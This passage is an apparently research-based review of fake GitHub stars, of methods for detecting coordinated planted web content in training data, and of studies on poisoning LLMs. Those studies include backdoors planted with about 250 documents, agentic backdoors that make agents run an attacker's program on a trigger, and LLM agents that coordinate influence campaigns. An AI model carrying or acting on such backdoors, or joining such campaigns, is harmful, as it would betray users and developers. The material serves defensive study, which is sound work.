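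StarScout flagged 6.0 million of 326 million stars, 4.93 million of them by detecting lockstep behavior. Some were on famous projects, probably as camouflage, so the researchers narrowed the results to repositories that seemed to have benefited. Each repository had to have at least one month in which more than 50 suspected fake stars made up over half of its new stars, and suspected fake stars had to exceed 10% of its lifetime total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The problem grew sharply in 2024, and in July of that year 16.7% of repositories that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

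The researchers estimated StarScout's recall on a known malware campaign with 847 repositories and 15,672 accounts. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Recall may well be lower for a start-up that pays real developers, because the malware network relied on the kind of reused accounts that StarScout is good at finding.

Precision was harder to estimate, since nobody outside GitHub could say which stars were fake. The researchers checked instead how much of what they had flagged was gone by January 2025:

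| | Flagged, after narrowing | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| Accounts deleted | 57.1% | 3.5% |

The gap is strong evidence that something was wrong with these repositories, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake. Many had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub might have deleted them for malware or copyright violations whether or not their stars were fake. The narrowing also mattered a great deal, since only 14.4% of the repositories flagged for throwaway accounts had disappeared before it was applied. The researchers say that even 99% precision would mean about 180 wrongly accused repositories, and that StarScout's evidence alone does not justify punishing anyone.

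Few of the campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub's trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the association turned slightly negative. Shen and colleagues likewise found in an experiment that bought stars did not attract users. However, fake stars can get a repository past a dataset filter more easily than they can win over developers. If the filter accepts every repository with at least 5 stars, a single order of 50 is more than enough to pass it.

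The counts end in December 2024, but the practice has continued. On 1 December 2026 the security company JFrog found 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised game cheats and led to malware. The 1,557 accounts behind them had given one another about 340,000 stars, according to *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers had created more than 1,500 of the repositories in 11 hours. That many shared stars in so short a time would easily meet StarScout's definition of lockstep, but StarScout's design allows for an update every three months. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog's researchers think the attackers expected their pages to last no more than a couple of days. A quarterly check may be soon enough to clean a training set, but it is far too late to protect an AI agent that searches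 GitHub on the day the pages appear.

### Bought people and missing records

Some fake engagement comes from real people. He and colleagues describe platforms on which users star each other's projects for a reward, and a company that offered gifts for stars. A perfect bot detector would classify these people as human and accept their stars. A lockstep search can still find them if the same people serve many customers. It misses throwaway bots, which act only once and so never form a lockstep group, but each of those bots looks suspicious by itself.

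StarScout found both throwaway accounts, which made up about 32% of the accounts in the campaigns, and lockstep accounts, which stayed active for about as long as ordinary users. Of all the campaign accounts, 78% did almost nothing except give stars, while about 15% also uploaded code and created repositories. When the researchers inspected a sample of these busier accounts by hand, they could not always tell whether the owner was real.

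| Source of the engagement | Examining each account | Searching for lockstep |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway bots | Often works, because they are new and nearly empty | Fails, because they act only once |
| Crude bots that serve many customers | Works | Works |
| Bots that use a language model to post convincingly | May fail | Works if they boost the same items |
| Real people who serve many customers | Fails, because they are human | Works if they act within the time window |
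| Real people who give one star for a gift | Fails | Fails |

People who star a GitHub project in exchange for a gift produce a sudden burst of stars, but so do projects that become popular honestly. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, found that projects tend to gain stars fastest just after their public release and speed up again after new versions. An investigator would therefore need other evidence, such as the advertisement that offered the gift.

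Comparing several measures of popularity gives only limited assurance that engagement is real. *The Software Supply Chain as a Market for Lemons* (Williams, 2026) reviewed 252 web sources and 870 Reddit threads about choosing software. People often suggested replacing one low-effort signal with another or combining several, but sellers can now fake the alternatives too. One malware operation had inflated stars, downloads and reviews at the same time.

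The types of device behind the downloads gave that operation away. Its programs ran only on Windows and macOS, but about 37,460 of their more than 44,000 downloads on SourceForge, another site for sharing software, appeared to come from Android devices, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026). The stars that Shen and colleagues bought had a similar flaw, because they all came from accounts created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase.

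Outsiders are losing access to such details. GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) announced in June that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to list who had starred it, because spammers were using the lists to collect users' information. In September GitHub added a replacement that gives the number of new stars per day and week but no usernames (Tianzhou, *The New GitHub Star History API*). Outside researchers can use it to find repositories with bursts of stars, but not to check whether the same accounts caused them. GHArchive could fill the gap if it continues to record who gave each star.

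Reddit has never shown the public who voted for a comment, so only Reddit can search its votes for lockstep groups.

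## Finding planted content from the documents themselves

A developer who builds a training set from Common Crawl can search only each page's text, address and crawl date, not votes or usernames. Suppose a vitamin company has planted an article on 200 websites. The developer can look for copied wording, signs that the same people run the sites, suspicious changes to old pages, and pages that are closer in meaning than independent writers would produce.

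### Copied wording

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Many developers therefore use MinHash, a method from 1997 that picks out likely near-duplicates:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words.
2. Define the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either.
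3. Apply a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. Keep only the smallest number for each document.
4. Repeat this with many hash functions, so that each document has a short list of smallest numbers.
5. Divide the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two documents match if all *r* numbers agree in at least one band.

The method works because the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity, as *Topic Discovery in Massive Text Corpora Based on Min-Hashing* (2018) explains. Any of the sequences found in either document is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the documents agree only if that sequence is in both. All the numbers in one band therefore agree with probability s^r, and the chance of a match in at least one band is:

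probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, aiming to catch documents that were at least 75% similar. Hugging Face compares this with the setting for RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, which used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Similarity of the two documents | FineWeb setting | RefinedWeb setting |
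|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

More hash functions make the cut-off sharper but need more computing power. Checking the candidates afterwards also reduces false matches. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first removes exact copies, then uses MinHash to find candidates, and finally counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. The developers skip the last check for some very long or repetitive documents, accepting some false matches in return for speed.

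Light rewording can defeat MinHash. A 100-word text contains 96 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.90, and MinHash will almost certainly match them. Changing ten words spread evenly through the text alters about 50 sequences. The similarity drops to 46/146, or 0.32, and the FineWeb setting would match the two versions only about once in 700 attempts, although a reader would easily recognise them as the same text.

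MinHash can also miss exact copies inside longer documents. If someone pastes the same 100-word comment into two unrelated forum threads of 2,000 words each, the threads have a similarity of only about 0.02. To find the comment, the developer has to search for repeated passages, as the Olmo developers did in their last step. *SoftDedup* (2024) describes suffix arrays as the usual tool for finding exact repeats. A suffix array is a list of every position in the text, sorted so that identical passages end up next to each other.

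### Counting copies before deleting them

Developers mostly use these methods to delete duplicates. FineWeb's pipeline keeps one randomly chosen document from each group of near-duplicates. This weakens a copied campaign, because the model trains on the vitamin article once per crawl instead of up to 200 times. Deleting the copies also destroys the best evidence of the campaign, so the developer has to count them first.

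Some developers already keep such counts for other reasons. *FineWeb2* records the size of each group of duplicates. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes saving the total number of copies of a document and the number of crawls and domains in which it appears. The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers European Portuguese, lets users keep every duplicate and label it with its group and the group's size.

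The number of domains on which near-duplicates appear is particularly useful. *K2-V2* (2025) found that small groups of near-duplicates typically came from one page that someone had edited over the years, such as a staff list, while groups of 1,000 or more came from mass copying. Three hundred versions of a staff list on one university site over ten years are unremarkable, but 300 copies of a vitamin article on 200 domains in one month are worth investigating. A press release could also produce that second pattern.

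Developers also use the number of copies to decide how often a model should read a text, which could help a manipulator. FineWeb2's quality filters removed an unusually large share of the documents that appeared only once and of those with the most copies. The developers therefore gave extra weight to documents in between, and repeated those with the best-scoring number of copies ten times. The Portuguese pipeline gives more weight to larger groups of copies but limits it for very large groups, which it treats as a sign of spam or boilerplate. A planted article with a moderate number of copies might get more weight than an honest article that appeared once. Neither paper tested this, but it would be a reason to check who published the copies before using their number as a sign of quality.

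Text that appears only once is not necessarily more trustworthy. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls instead of within each one, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They then trained models on the kept text and on the removed text from one of these crawls. The kept text, a tenth of the original, gave worse results and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Planted text that a language model writes afresh for every site would also survive deduplication.

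### Who runs the sites

Two hundred copies might come from one company or from 200 newspapers running the same agency story, so the developer needs to know who runs the sites. Sometimes the web address is enough to show this. *Link by link* (2025), by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, describes the Pravda network as a central domain with dozens of subdomains. A subdomain is a prefix to the main domain name, and normally only the owner of the main domain can create one. Grouping pages by main domain would therefore show that dozens of apparent sources were one. The developer would have to make exceptions for blogging services, which give each customer a subdomain.

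Separate domains require other evidence:

- **Registration records** give the date on which someone registered a domain and the company that handled it, though owners can usually hide their names. Forty health sites registered through the same company on the same afternoon probably belong together.
- **Analytics codes** are identifiers in a page's code that tell a visitor-counting service which customer's account to use. Two sites with the same code normally report to the same account.
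- **Templates** determine a site's layout. An unusual layout with the same mistakes on forty sites suggests a common builder.
- **Sitemaps** list a site's pages for search engines, often with the date of the last change. They can partly replace the publication times that a crawl date does not provide.

As with shared links, rare matches are stronger evidence. An analytics code found on forty sites is much better evidence of common ownership than a free template found on a million. It is not conclusive, because a marketing agency may use one account for many unrelated clients. Even if the sites do have the same owner, that does not prove they are deceptive.

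Links between sites are weaker evidence. ISD found 919 outside sites that had linked to the Pravda network between July 2024 and July 2025. They included *The Washington Post* and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and had identified the material as part of a Russia-aligned operation. Treating every linking site as a member of the network would wrongly include both.

Most of this evidence is missing from a finished training set. Text extraction removes templates and analytics codes, and registration records were never on the page. A developer couldn't practically look up those records for billions of documents, but could do so for the few thousand groups with the most suspicious counts. The records may change after the crawl, so the check works best soon afterward. A careful operator can avoid sharing registrations and codes between sites, but then has to set up and maintain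 each site separately, which is more work than asking a language model to reword an article.

### Changes between crawls

Common Crawl often revisits pages, so developers can compare the versions. Most changes are innocent, like the edits to the staff lists in K2-V2. Changes between one crawl and the next are more suspicious if the same sentence about a vitamin brand appears on fifty unrelated old pages, or if a long-established recipe site becomes a supplement shop because someone bought its lapsed domain.

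Comparing versions also helps with comments in long threads. The 100-word comment made up only 5% of its thread, but it may be most of what changed since the previous crawl. If the developer compares only the added text, two pasted copies of the comment will match even though their threads don't.

This works only if the earlier version still exists. Olmo's pipeline usually discards it, but FineWeb keeps more old versions because it removes duplicates only within each crawl. Even then, the crawler may not return for months. Rotating advertisements and lists of related articles would cause false alarms, because the same text can appear on thousands of pages at once.

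### What quality filters and AI-text detectors measure

A good quality filter may still let planted content through. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, was made with a filter for educational value. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3, to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and kept every page in FineWeb that it rated 3 or higher. On the remaining 50,000 scored pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%, with Llama's scores treated as the correct answers. The 82% therefore measures agreement with Llama about educational value, and nobody checked whether the pages were true or who had written them.

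Models trained on the pages the filter selected did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, as intended. The filter favoured pages on education, history, culture and politics, and removed many on business and entertainment. It would probably reject a crude vitamin advertisement, but it might rate highly a polished false account of a war, or Zhemao's articles about the silver mine that never existed.

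Some detectors of AI-written text calculate perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word. Others slightly reword a passage and check how much less probable it becomes, and still others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. None of these methods tests whether the writer is deceiving anyone, so they can flag an honest shop owner who used a chatbot to polish her product descriptions and miss a paid commenter who wrote every word himself. In one retrieval experiment, a perplexity test failed to pick out planted comments.

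A detector's high score may also depend on how it was tested. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate posts written by a language model from real posts in the same Telegram channels. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96. But all the machine-written posts came from one model, and the same kind of classifier scored 0.66 at separating real posts from older real posts. The first classifier may therefore have relied partly on differences in subject.

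### Agreement in meaning

If a manipulator rewords every copy, a developer can compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer can compare two lists by cosine similarity, as with two accounts. Some embedding models work across languages, so a Russian sentence gets nearly the same numbers as its English translation. *SoftDedup* cites researchers who already use embeddings to remove redundant training data. Here too, the developer would have to count the matching texts before deleting them.

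Agreement alone is not enough to identify planted content, because honest writers also agree. Hundreds of health sites may correctly state that vitamin D helps the body absorb calcium. Agreement is more suspicious if the claim is unusual, if the same few sites agree on many subjects, or if some sites agree far more than others that cover the same news.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well this works when a language model writes every message differently. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. A Telegram channel broadcasts posts to subscribers, so for this purpose it resembles a website. The researchers then added invented campaigns to copies of the data, so they knew which channels a detector should find.

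Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in the style of a real one, plus one or four posts that promoted a fictional claim. The researchers varied whether the channels copied or reworded the claim, whether they posted it within five minutes or over six hours, and whether they included a link. They tested 20 combinations and generated each three times.

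They compared five detectors. Four looked for pairs of channels with identical posts, the same links, similar words, or similar meanings, and counted the matches. Dividing by the channels' activity stopped busy news channels from dominating the results:

strength of the tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by the first channel × posts by the second)

Twenty matches between two channels with 100 posts each give a strength of 0.2, but between two channels with 2,000 posts each they give only 0.01. A channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest ties. The fifth detector looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict. These are some of the AUROC results for campaigns of ten channels:

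| Campaign | Identical text | Same links | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
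| Vague claim, reworded, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claim, in each channel's own style, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Comparing meanings found every campaign that promoted its claim four times a day, including those in two languages. The results in the last two rows would be nearly useless in practice, although they look respectable. Of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious, on average one belonged to the campaign in the first of these rows, and 0.3 in the second. Some real channels resembled each other more than the campaign's channels did.

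Lowering the threshold would catch more of the campaign but also flag more real channels. For the last campaign in the table, finding eight of the ten channels meant flagging 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32 if all 195 were active, so only about one in five flagged channels belonged to the campaign. The errors were also politically uneven, affecting 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Comparing words during the June war between Israel and Iran, by contrast, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same agencies or repeat one another tend to be most at risk of being wrongly flagged, so a developer who removed everything above the threshold could remove much of one side's reporting.

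These results apply more directly to websites than to forum comments. The detector combined many posts by the same channel, which a developer can do for pages on the same domain but not for comments without usernames. It also compared only posts made within six hours of each other. A developer with only monthly crawl dates would have to compare far more pages, and more of them would agree by chance.

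### Does timing outlast wording?

Network structure may still reveal accounts that act together after a language model has reworded their messages, but the accounts can hide their timing by spreading out their posts. In *TeleTwin*, spreading the posts over six hours lowered the timing detector's AUROC from at least 0.95 to between 0.42 and 0.54, while comparing meanings still worked. Methods that look for coordination over longer periods might detect a six-hour pattern, but they would also match more coincidences.

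How easily a manipulator can spread posts out over time depends on the goal. Someone who wants to influence a model's training can post over months with almost no disadvantage. The posts in a pump-and-dump scheme have to appear fairly close together in time, however well a language model rewords them.

The evidence for network structure is more encouraging, but it comes from agents that were not trying to hide. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 users, all played by the same language model. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, and half of those 40 agreed with the campaign. In the first version, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also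 discussed strategy every five rounds. Each version was run three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to one another's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | not given |
| Similarity of which posts they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of their own posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

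Even the campaigners who knew only their goal reposted much of the same material and wrote similar posts. Once they knew who their teammates were, they reposted one another about as heavily as they did with a joint strategy. A campaign of AI agents might therefore leave a visible network even if no one planned it.

However, the researchers measured coordination and did not test whether a detector could find it. With only ten campaigners, the same accounts were bound to keep encountering one another. The campaigners also had the same instructions, while the ordinary users had varied profiles, which probably explains part of the difference in their writing. An operator could tell agents to avoid one another's posts, but then they would no longer amplify one another. A developer with only a text dataset would not see the reposts.

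Timing and network structure are thus useful only while a campaign depends on them. Comparing meanings worked best in *TeleTwin* because a campaign cannot entirely abandon its message, though it can repeat the message less often. Rewording also does not hide shared infrastructure, but neither experiment included that signal.

### Are simulated campaigns realistic?

Simulated campaigns may be easier to find than real ones. The channels in *TeleTwin* were new, whereas real operators often use old accounts. The simulated channels' ordinary posts all responded to the same day's headlines, and nobody changed tactics after being detected. Human operators might also write more varied posts than one language model does.

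Simulated campaigns may also be harder to find than real ones, because real operators make mistakes that a simulation leaves out. The 68 TikTok accounts that promoted one candidate, for example, had matching usernames and watermarks. Other operators may reuse an analytics code or forget to remove a link. Real campaigns also usually promote something that an investigator can search for, unlike the vague rumours in the hardest *TeleTwin* tests.

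How well a detector works depends on the ordinary users as well as the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model played 100 of the channels. When they placed a reworded campaign there, the AUROC for detecting it by comparing meanings fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. This was mainly because the simulated channels were too alike. Even without a campaign, their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts than before, which diluted the signal. A simulation can therefore make a detector look much worse than it is, and detection could also become harder on the real web if honest writers increasingly use the same few language models.

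In the simulation, some ordinary channels that had read the campaign's posts began repeating its claims in their own words. In each of two tests with a reworded campaign, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had done this. A detector that relies on agreement in meaning cannot distinguish the people a campaign has persuaded from the people who run it.

The comparisons within *TeleTwin* are more reliable than the individual scores. When the researchers changed only the timing or only the wording, the corresponding detector failed, and there is little reason to expect it to work against a real campaign that made the same change. The perfect scores for comparing meanings are less likely to hold in real campaigns, because they depend on how varied the surrounding posts are and how often the campaign repeats itself.

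## How much planted text it takes to change a trained model

How often a campaign has to repeat its message depends on what its operators want a model to learn. Researchers have installed a simple backdoor with about 250 documents. Changing which car brand a model prefers took thousands of short texts, and most of the effect disappeared once the researchers turned the model into a chatbot. A campaign that needs more text leaves more for investigators to find.

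### Getting text into a dataset

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could actually do so.

One way to plant data is to buy expired domains. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later developers receive from it. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. In a simulated attack, they replaced 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025%, and the trained model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

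An attacker can also time false edits to Wikipedia so that they are live when a periodic snapshot copies the article. Editors undo much of the vandalism on the site within minutes, but developers train on the snapshots, which keep the false text. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot if Wikipedia had not blocked the accounts or limited their edits. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

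The researchers also looked for real attacks on two image datasets by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found no attacks. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. Looking for changed files alone would have produced many false alarms. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched the original file, presumably in most cases because a site had resized or compressed them.

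### Surviving later training

Planted text that reaches the dataset may still have no effect on the finished product. Training on web text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and good answers, and often through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They choose this later data carefully, and training on it may overwrite what the model learned from the planted text.

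Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* on models with 604 million to 7 billion weights. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), of which they had planted 0.1%. They had four goals. Three were to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or obey harmful requests after a trigger. The fourth was to make it prefer one product or false fact to its alternative without any trigger.

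Every attack except the harmful-request backdoor survived both kinds of later training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and still worked when the researchers planted only 0.001% of the tokens. The harmful-request backdoor failed before any safety training began, because the models had not learned to give coherent answers to such requests. A complicated behaviour may therefore need more planted text than a simple one.

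### A backdoor from 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues measured planted text as a share of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text. To reach a share of 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 100 million tokens in a dataset of 100 billion tokens and a billion in a dataset of a trillion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output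 by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The researchers saw the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they planted the examples during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

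Souly and colleagues did not give their 13-billion-weight models the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean web text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also warn that planting other behaviours may take more documents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more demanding backdoor through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. From the planted text, the models learned to run a program from the attacker's server when they saw the trigger. All later training used clean data.

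| Trigger, with 0.1% of tokens planted | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing the word "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The percentages are shares of test requests on which the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts. Larger models were more vulnerable, but these results required far more than 250 documents. In another run, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens, so 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents. With those 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the program on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was lower, 0.8%, in a run with twenty times as much planted text, so neither number is precise. Still, the backdoor was much weaker than the one Souly and colleagues produced with a tenth as many documents.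 The researchers did not try the file path with so little text, and it might have worked better.

Their results are discouraging for anyone who filters text by its format. Some of the planted documents imitated conversations with a chatbot, which a filter could look for. Others stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the planted documents were prose and on 3.2% when they were imitated conversations.

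Backdoors do not always survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during instruction tuning, and clean preference training then deactivated it. Preference training had almost no effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted at an earlier stage of training, in the web text. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether timing explains the different results.

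### Changing what a model prefers

The figure of 250 documents is for a rare trigger, and it is a poor guide to how many documents it would take to make a model promote a vitamin brand. The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts the planted documents. A claim that one vitamin brand is the best has to compete with all the other text about vitamins in the training data, and it has to affect answers to ordinary questions, which don't contain a trigger.

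Experiments with false facts suggest that changing a model's beliefs takes more text. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to accept a false fact after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, and implausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Both experiments used fine-tuning, in which the false documents make up much of the training text, so a campaign on the open web might need more documents.

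Graf and colleagues tested whether text planted in the original training data changed a model's preferences. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers about each pair that favoured the first company. They planted 40 in the training text and kept the other 20 for testing. They counted a model as preferring a company if it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often models preferred the promoted company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

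| Weights in the model | Stage | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Base model | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million | After instruction tuning | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | Base model | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 260 million | After instruction tuning | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | Base model | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | After instruction tuning | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

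At the highest dose, the shift in the largest model fell from 19 points to about 3 after tuning. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, 3 points may be little more than noise. The planted texts in these runs also looked like chat transcripts, which are easy to filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but the shift after tuning was −0.3.

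In the base models, the absolute amount of planted text seems to matter for preferences too. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so 0.01% of the smallest model's training text was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the text for a model with 709 million weights was about 284,000. These similar amounts shifted preferences by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, although the planted share was ten times smaller for the larger model. A bigger dataset may therefore offer little protection before instruction tuning, which removed more of the effect in the larger models.

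The preferences were more persistent in Zhang and colleagues' models, which still favoured the promoted products and false facts after both kinds of later training, even at 7 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million planted tokens over 100 comparisons, or about a million each, while Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens for a single comparison at the highest dose. The amount of text therefore doesn't explain why the preference faded in Graf and colleagues' experiment but lasted in Zhang and colleagues'. The difference in later training data may be the reason, but nobody has tested this. Both papers compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so neither shows how often a chatbot would recommend the product in its own words.

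For someone who only wants to make models worse, as Poison Fountain's organisers do, the share of the dataset matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with random corruption and measured their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poisoned tokens)^a

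C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. If a were 1, cutting the share of bad pages to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. Because the damage depends on the share, a fixed number of bad pages does less harm as the dataset grows. In the models that Souly and colleagues trained, however, a fixed number of backdoor documents kept working as the dataset grew.

### A comment's chance of reaching the dataset

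All of these training experiments put the planted text straight into the dataset. Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get that far. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first probability, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing online and instead replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the public tools behind Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Basic rules on length, symbols and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality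 filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters passed about 5.5% of the pages.

The planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed the filters, since the filters score whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. Having a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve the comments' survival.

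Advertisements show why each step needs measuring. Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. About 6% of the slots put text on the page itself, none of it from advertisers. The second probability is therefore practically zero, and so is the product, however many pages carry advertisements.

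Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When the researchers did this to poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them. A meaningless trigger word survived in 6.7%, and a trigger followed by gibberish in 1.2%. Rewriting would remove most backdoors of the kind Souly and colleagues installed but leave most disguised advertising in place.

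The 0.13% is rough, and the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Other developers may crawl and filter differently. The researchers say they may have overestimated how many pages accept comments, because a saved page may not show a site's defences against bots. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

### Can detectors see a campaign this small?

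If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a coordinated campaign may be very hard to detect. The final mix for Olmo 3 drew on 3.15 billion web documents, so 250 planted ones would be one in 12.6 million. A detector that found 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 240 planted documents and 3.15 million others.

That is a good reason not to rely on searching the finished dataset. But if the attacker used comments, the 250 documents are only the part of the campaign that got through. Working backwards from Graf and colleagues' rates gives the size of the campaign at each earlier step. These numbers are arithmetic and not observations:

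| Step | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages tried | – | about 190,000 |
| Comments placed | 3.4% | about 6,300 |
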